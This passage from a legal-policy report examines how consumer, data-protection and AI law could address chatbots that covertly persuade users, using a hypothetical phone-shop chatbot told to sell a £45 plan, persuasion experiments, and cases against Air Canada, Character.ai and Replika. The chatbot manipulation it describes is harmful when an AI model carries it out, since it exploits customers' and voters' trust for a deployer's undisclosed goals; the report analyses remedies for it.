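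The average-consumer test allows some flexibility. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Compass Banca* that an average consumer's decisions may still be impaired by cognitive biases. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive goes further, allowing authorities to assess a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person who experienced it. An authority that followed this guidance would ask how the chatbot's pitch affected a customer who uses four gigabytes a month. But the guidance does not bind courts, and the authority would need to find out what information the shop's system had about her.

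The proposed Digital Fairness Act would change the definition of vulnerability, and commentators differ on how much this would help. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But the wording quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog covers a misfortune or circumstance only if it is "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". That might include a recent bereavement but almost certainly not a long day at work.

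DSA Observatory (2026) instead proposed treating the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of the professional care that traders owe their customers. This would shift attention from the customer's weaknesses to the trader's conduct. In the phone shop, an authority could start with the instruction to sell the £45 plan to everyone, and would not have to prove that this customer was unusually easy to persuade.

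### Identity without intent

Most of these disclosure rules require a company to say that its chatbot is an AI, but the political experiments support disclosing the chatbot's purpose.

Identity disclosure is still useful because it stops a chatbot from posing as a survivor of abuse or a licensed counsellor. It is also easy to enforce, since anyone can open the chat and check for the notice. A company's goals are harder to disclose. Its instructions to the chatbot may run to many pages, a vague phrase such as "helps you find the right plan" would reveal nothing, and a regulator could catch a false statement only by comparing it with the instructions.

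These are reasons to draft a duty to disclose intent narrowly, but not to abandon it. The EU already requires political advertisers to name their sponsors. Article 11 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would make influencers disclose their commercial intent in every post, using the word "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". That rule would cover an influencer paid by the phone shop to praise the £45 plan, but not the shop's own chatbot. A similar rule for chatbots could cover only instructions to favour particular products, and require a notice beside the recommendation. The experiment with labelled e-books suggests that even this notice might change few people's choices, but it would give the customer a specific statement to question and, if it proved false, to complain about.

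## Legal rights to cancel, withdraw and complain

If the phone customer learns about the chatbot's sales goal after signing, she may care more about getting out of her two-year contract than about whether the shop broke a disclosure rule. Since the 1960s, consumer law has dealt with high-pressure sellers partly by letting buyers cancel. The right to cancel works best when the persuasion ends in a purchase.

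### Door-to-door selling

A cooling-off period is a short time in which a buyer can cancel a contract without giving a reason. Britain adopted one in 1964 for goods bought on hire purchase, and American states soon copied it. In 1972 the FTC issued a rule that gives people three business days to cancel purchases they make at home.

The FTC's reasons, published in the Federal Register (1972), came largely from public hearings in Washington and Chicago. Salesmen got into homes by pretending to conduct surveys or offering free gifts. Once they were inside, the buyer couldn't end the conversation by walking out and had no other prices to compare. The editor of a Chicago newspaper's complaints column reported that buyers often couldn't explain why they had signed. A typical answer was "I was lonely and he was somebody to talk to", and a user could say the same about a companion app.

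A cooling-off period lets the buyer reconsider the purchase after the seller has gone. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) cites an economic analysis that states the underlying assumption: the right works if, before it expires, the buyer's preferences return to what they would have been without the sales technique.

That assumption holds better for pressure than for changed beliefs. Embarrassment fades when the salesman leaves, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that some of a chatbot's effect on opinions can last at least a month. The phone customer might therefore reconsider the £45 plan while still overestimating how much data she needs.

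In the United States, the rule would not help her anyway, because the FTC does not apply it to sales made entirely over the internet (*Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes*, 2015).

### How often people cancel

Few people seem to use cooling-off periods. In a 1981 FTC-commissioned survey of more than 1,400 consumers, many had recently bought something from a direct seller, but none had used the three-day cooling-off rule to cancel. Most buyers were very satisfied with their purchases, but 82% received their goods after the three days had passed, so they could not have discovered any faults in time. Some of the 28 less satisfied buyers did nothing because they didn't want to offend the salesperson.

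In 2010 Sovern surveyed American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right to cancel, 35% said no customer ever cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. These are their own estimates, and only about a tenth of the businesses Sovern's team called agreed to answer.

Among sellers who gave customers only a written notice of their right to cancel, 53% reported that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Mentioning the right seemed to make cancellations more likely, but this comparison doesn't prove it did, because sellers who mention it may differ in other ways.

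The right to cancel may be valuable even though few people use it. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that sellers may be offering better deals so that buyers don't want to cancel, though the right may also do no good. People also grow attached to what they have. In an experiment that Sovern describes, people received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about nine in ten kept what they were given.

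A stronger cooling-off rule would cancel the sale unless the buyer confirmed it later. An American model law proposed this in 1970 for sales away from the seller's premises. Research at Deakin University in Australia gives the idea some support. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that people offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

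The phone customer's confirmation request should also give her new information, such as what every plan would cost at her actual usage. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, some people gave up their book once they learned which books were sponsored. But satisfied customers would have to confirm too, and some would miss the message and lose a plan they wanted.

### Fourteen days in the EU

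EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, traders have also had to provide a prominent online withdrawal function, as De Smedt explains. The customer clicks a clearly labelled button and then confirms. The law firm Edwin Coe summarises the principle as that a contract should be no harder to cancel than to enter. Germany proposed the measure after its experience with a compulsory cancellation button, according to Hogan Lovells.

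There is better evidence of what people think of this right than of how often they use it. In the European Commission's 2017 evaluation, published by the Council of the EU, consumers and national authorities rated it among the most effective parts of the Consumer Rights Directive. Consumers knew about the right but knew much less about its exceptions and the special rules for digital content. An EU check reported by EU Reporter (2020) found that two in three web shops did not properly inform customers of their rights.

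In Germany, the phone customer could use the button to withdraw without proving that the chatbot manipulated her, or even knowing that it had a goal. This makes withdrawal one of her most useful controls, but she may discover the problem too late. For a service such as a phone plan, the 14 days normally start when she signs, and her first monthly bill arrives after they end. A period that ran until shortly after the first bill would suit her better, provided she paid for what she had used.

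### The Amazon Prime case

After a cooling-off period ends, how easily customers can leave a subscription depends on the seller's cancellation process. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over its paid membership, Prime, partly under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). The act requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms, get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

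The FTC alleged that Amazon used a checkout that led millions of people to join Prime without meaning to, and deliberately made cancelling difficult. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "The Iliad", and customers reportedly had to click through five pages on a computer or six on a phone, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement with FTC over ‘deceptive’ Prime program*. The FTC also alleged that executives rejected clearer designs between 2017 and 2022.

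Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The jury never decided the other allegations because the parties settled on 25 September 2025, the second day of a trial due to last about 30 days (Alston & Bird, 2025). Amazon maintained that it had always followed the law.

Under the settlement, which the FTC describes, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million people. It also had to:

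- give customers a clear button to decline Prime, instead of one reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping"
- disclose the price, renewal terms and cancellation procedure during sign-up
- let people cancel by the method they used to join, without difficulty, cost or delay
- pay for an independent supervisor to monitor the refunds.

The refunds average about $43 per person. The Week's *Amazon reaches ‘historic’ $2.5B Prime settlement* reports that Amazon had to send $51 automatically to people who had joined through a challenged sign-up page since June 2019 and barely used the service. They didn't have to complain or realise anything was wrong, because Amazon's records identified them, but some had waited six years. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it sued, called the settlement a "drop in the bucket" for a company with nearly $60 billion in annual profit.

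### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC also tried to make easy cancellation a general duty. It adopted the "click-to-cancel" rule in October 2024, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before the main requirements were due to take effect. According to the MS Law Group, the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis required for rules with an economic impact above $100 million.

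The decision brought back a rule from 1973 that covers only "prenotification plans", according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. In a typical plan, a book club announces its next title and sends it unless the member declines. The FTC restarted the rulemaking in March 2026 and asked for public comments by 13 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). Mondaq expects the process to take years. The FTC can still bring individual cases under ROSCA, as it did against Uber in 2025.

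Under the struck-down rule, a company could not make customers deal with a human agent or chatbot to cancel if they had joined online without doing so. Customers who had signed up through a chatbot did not have this protection. For them, a right to cancel by the same method might mean going back to the system that had persuaded them. A better rule would let everyone cancel without a conversation.

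### Cases against chatbot companies

Several prominent cases against companies with chatbots have concerned manipulation only indirectly, if at all. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal decided one that resembles the phone shop in some ways. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim the discount for bereaved travellers after buying a ticket. Moffatt had kept a screenshot. The airline argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal found that he had no reason to trust one page over another. It held the airline responsible and awarded him about C$650 in damages. Unlike the phone shop's chatbot, however, Air Canada's had made a false statement.

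Manipulation was more central to a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 against the owner of Character.ai and Google, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She alleged that the app's design had made him emotionally dependent on an AI companion. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. Judges assume at that stage that the allegations are true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app had manipulated him.

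Regulators can find it easier to act on data protection than on manipulation. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner €5 million in 2025 because the company lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, a clear privacy policy and effective age checks. The authority did not have to show that the companion chatbot manipulated anyone. Advocacy groups had accused Replika of manipulating users in a complaint to the FTC in January 2025, but a complaint alone does not prove the accusation.

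### Rights over data and automated decisions

Article 21 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets a person object at any time to a company using her data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. The phone customer could use this right to keep her payment history out of future sales messages, if she knew the shop was using it. It is less clear whether a recommendation she asked for counts as direct marketing.

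Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. A phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer could get an explanation of how the system had actually used the data. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

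The phone customer has the opposite problem, because the shop was willing to give her a contract and she made the decision herself. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't help her either. It gives people a right to an explanation when a company or public body uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a significant decision about them, and a sales chatbot is not normally one of those systems.

A voter whom a chatbot has covertly persuaded has even fewer options.

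| Right | What it applies to | Phone customer in Germany | Covertly persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw within 14 days | An online purchase | Can leave the contract | Has no purchase to cancel |
| Object to direct marketing | Use of personal data | Can limit future targeting | May be able to limit future targeting |
| Contest an automated decision | A decision about a person | Made the decision herself | Made the decision herself |
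| Get an explanation under the AI Act | A decision using certain high-risk systems | Made the decision herself | Made the decision herself |

Deleting the voter's data would not undo her change of mind. But regulators have occasionally tried to correct people's false beliefs. In the 1970s the FTC ordered the maker of Listerine to state in its advertising that the mouthwash did not prevent colds, after decades of ads claiming it did. An appeals court largely upheld the order in 1977. Such a correction would be harder to write for a chatbot that used only true but one-sided arguments, because there would be no false claim to correct.

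### Proving what happened

A witness at the FTC's hearings complained that salesmen made extravagant claims they could later deny. Los Angeles officials added that no company knew exactly what its salesmen said in people's living rooms. A company can keep every word of a chatbot conversation, but the customer may have no record once she closes the window.

The simplest remedy is to send her a transcript automatically. The GDPR already lets her request her personal data, which would probably include a conversation linked to her account, but she has to think to ask. A transcript would have proved Moffatt's claim without a screenshot, though it would not show the phone shop's instruction. Storing transcripts also creates a privacy risk, especially for companion apps. To reduce that risk, the user could keep the only copy and the company could keep a digital fingerprint, a short code that would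 no longer match the transcript if anyone changed the text.

The law could also require deployers to keep a dated record of each chatbot's purpose and instructions for auditors to inspect. This would expose a shop that told customers its chatbot was neutral but instructed it to sell the £45 plan. Auditors would still have to test the chatbot for biases learned in training.

A reversed burden of proof would make the company show that it acted properly. The EU's new product liability rules go partway towards this for software and other products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, can presume that its product was defective. But the rules cover harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help someone who overpaid for a phone plan. The Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022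 and withdrew them in 2025.

A court could be required to accept a customer's account of a chatbot's transcript and instructions if the shop could not produce them. This narrower rule seems fairer than making the shop prove that its chatbot had not influenced the customer, which would be unreasonable because even an honest shop could rarely do so.

Experiments could help show whether the chatbot caused her choice. In the e-book study, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book with the persuading chatbot, compared with 22.4% with the search page. So at least 63% of the people who chose a sponsored book with the chatbot would not have done so with the search page (38.8 ÷ 61.2). That would meet a "more likely than not" standard if a real shop's chatbot had a similar effect. But the covert chatbot that promoted basic income would have shifted only about one vote in a hundred, so hardly any voter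 could show that it had changed her vote.

Collective action avoids some of these difficulties. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, approved consumer organisations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any individual lost money or that the trader meant to cause harm. They could send test customers to the phone shop's chatbot and ask the court to order the shop to disclose the chatbot's instructions. The AI Act also lets anyone complain to the authorities about a suspected breach, including people who never used the chatbot.

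These routes don't depend on the customer noticing the persuasion, but they require an organisation with the money and expertise to investigate. A consumer group also has to identify a law that the chatbot has broken, which is hard when the chatbot has used only true statements to change someone's political views. If there has been a breach, the deployer's logs could help to prove it and put it right. Amazon used its records to find people who were owed refunds, and a court or regulator with the necessary powers could make a deployer use its logs to contact everyone its chatbot had tried to persuade and show them the chatbot's instructions.
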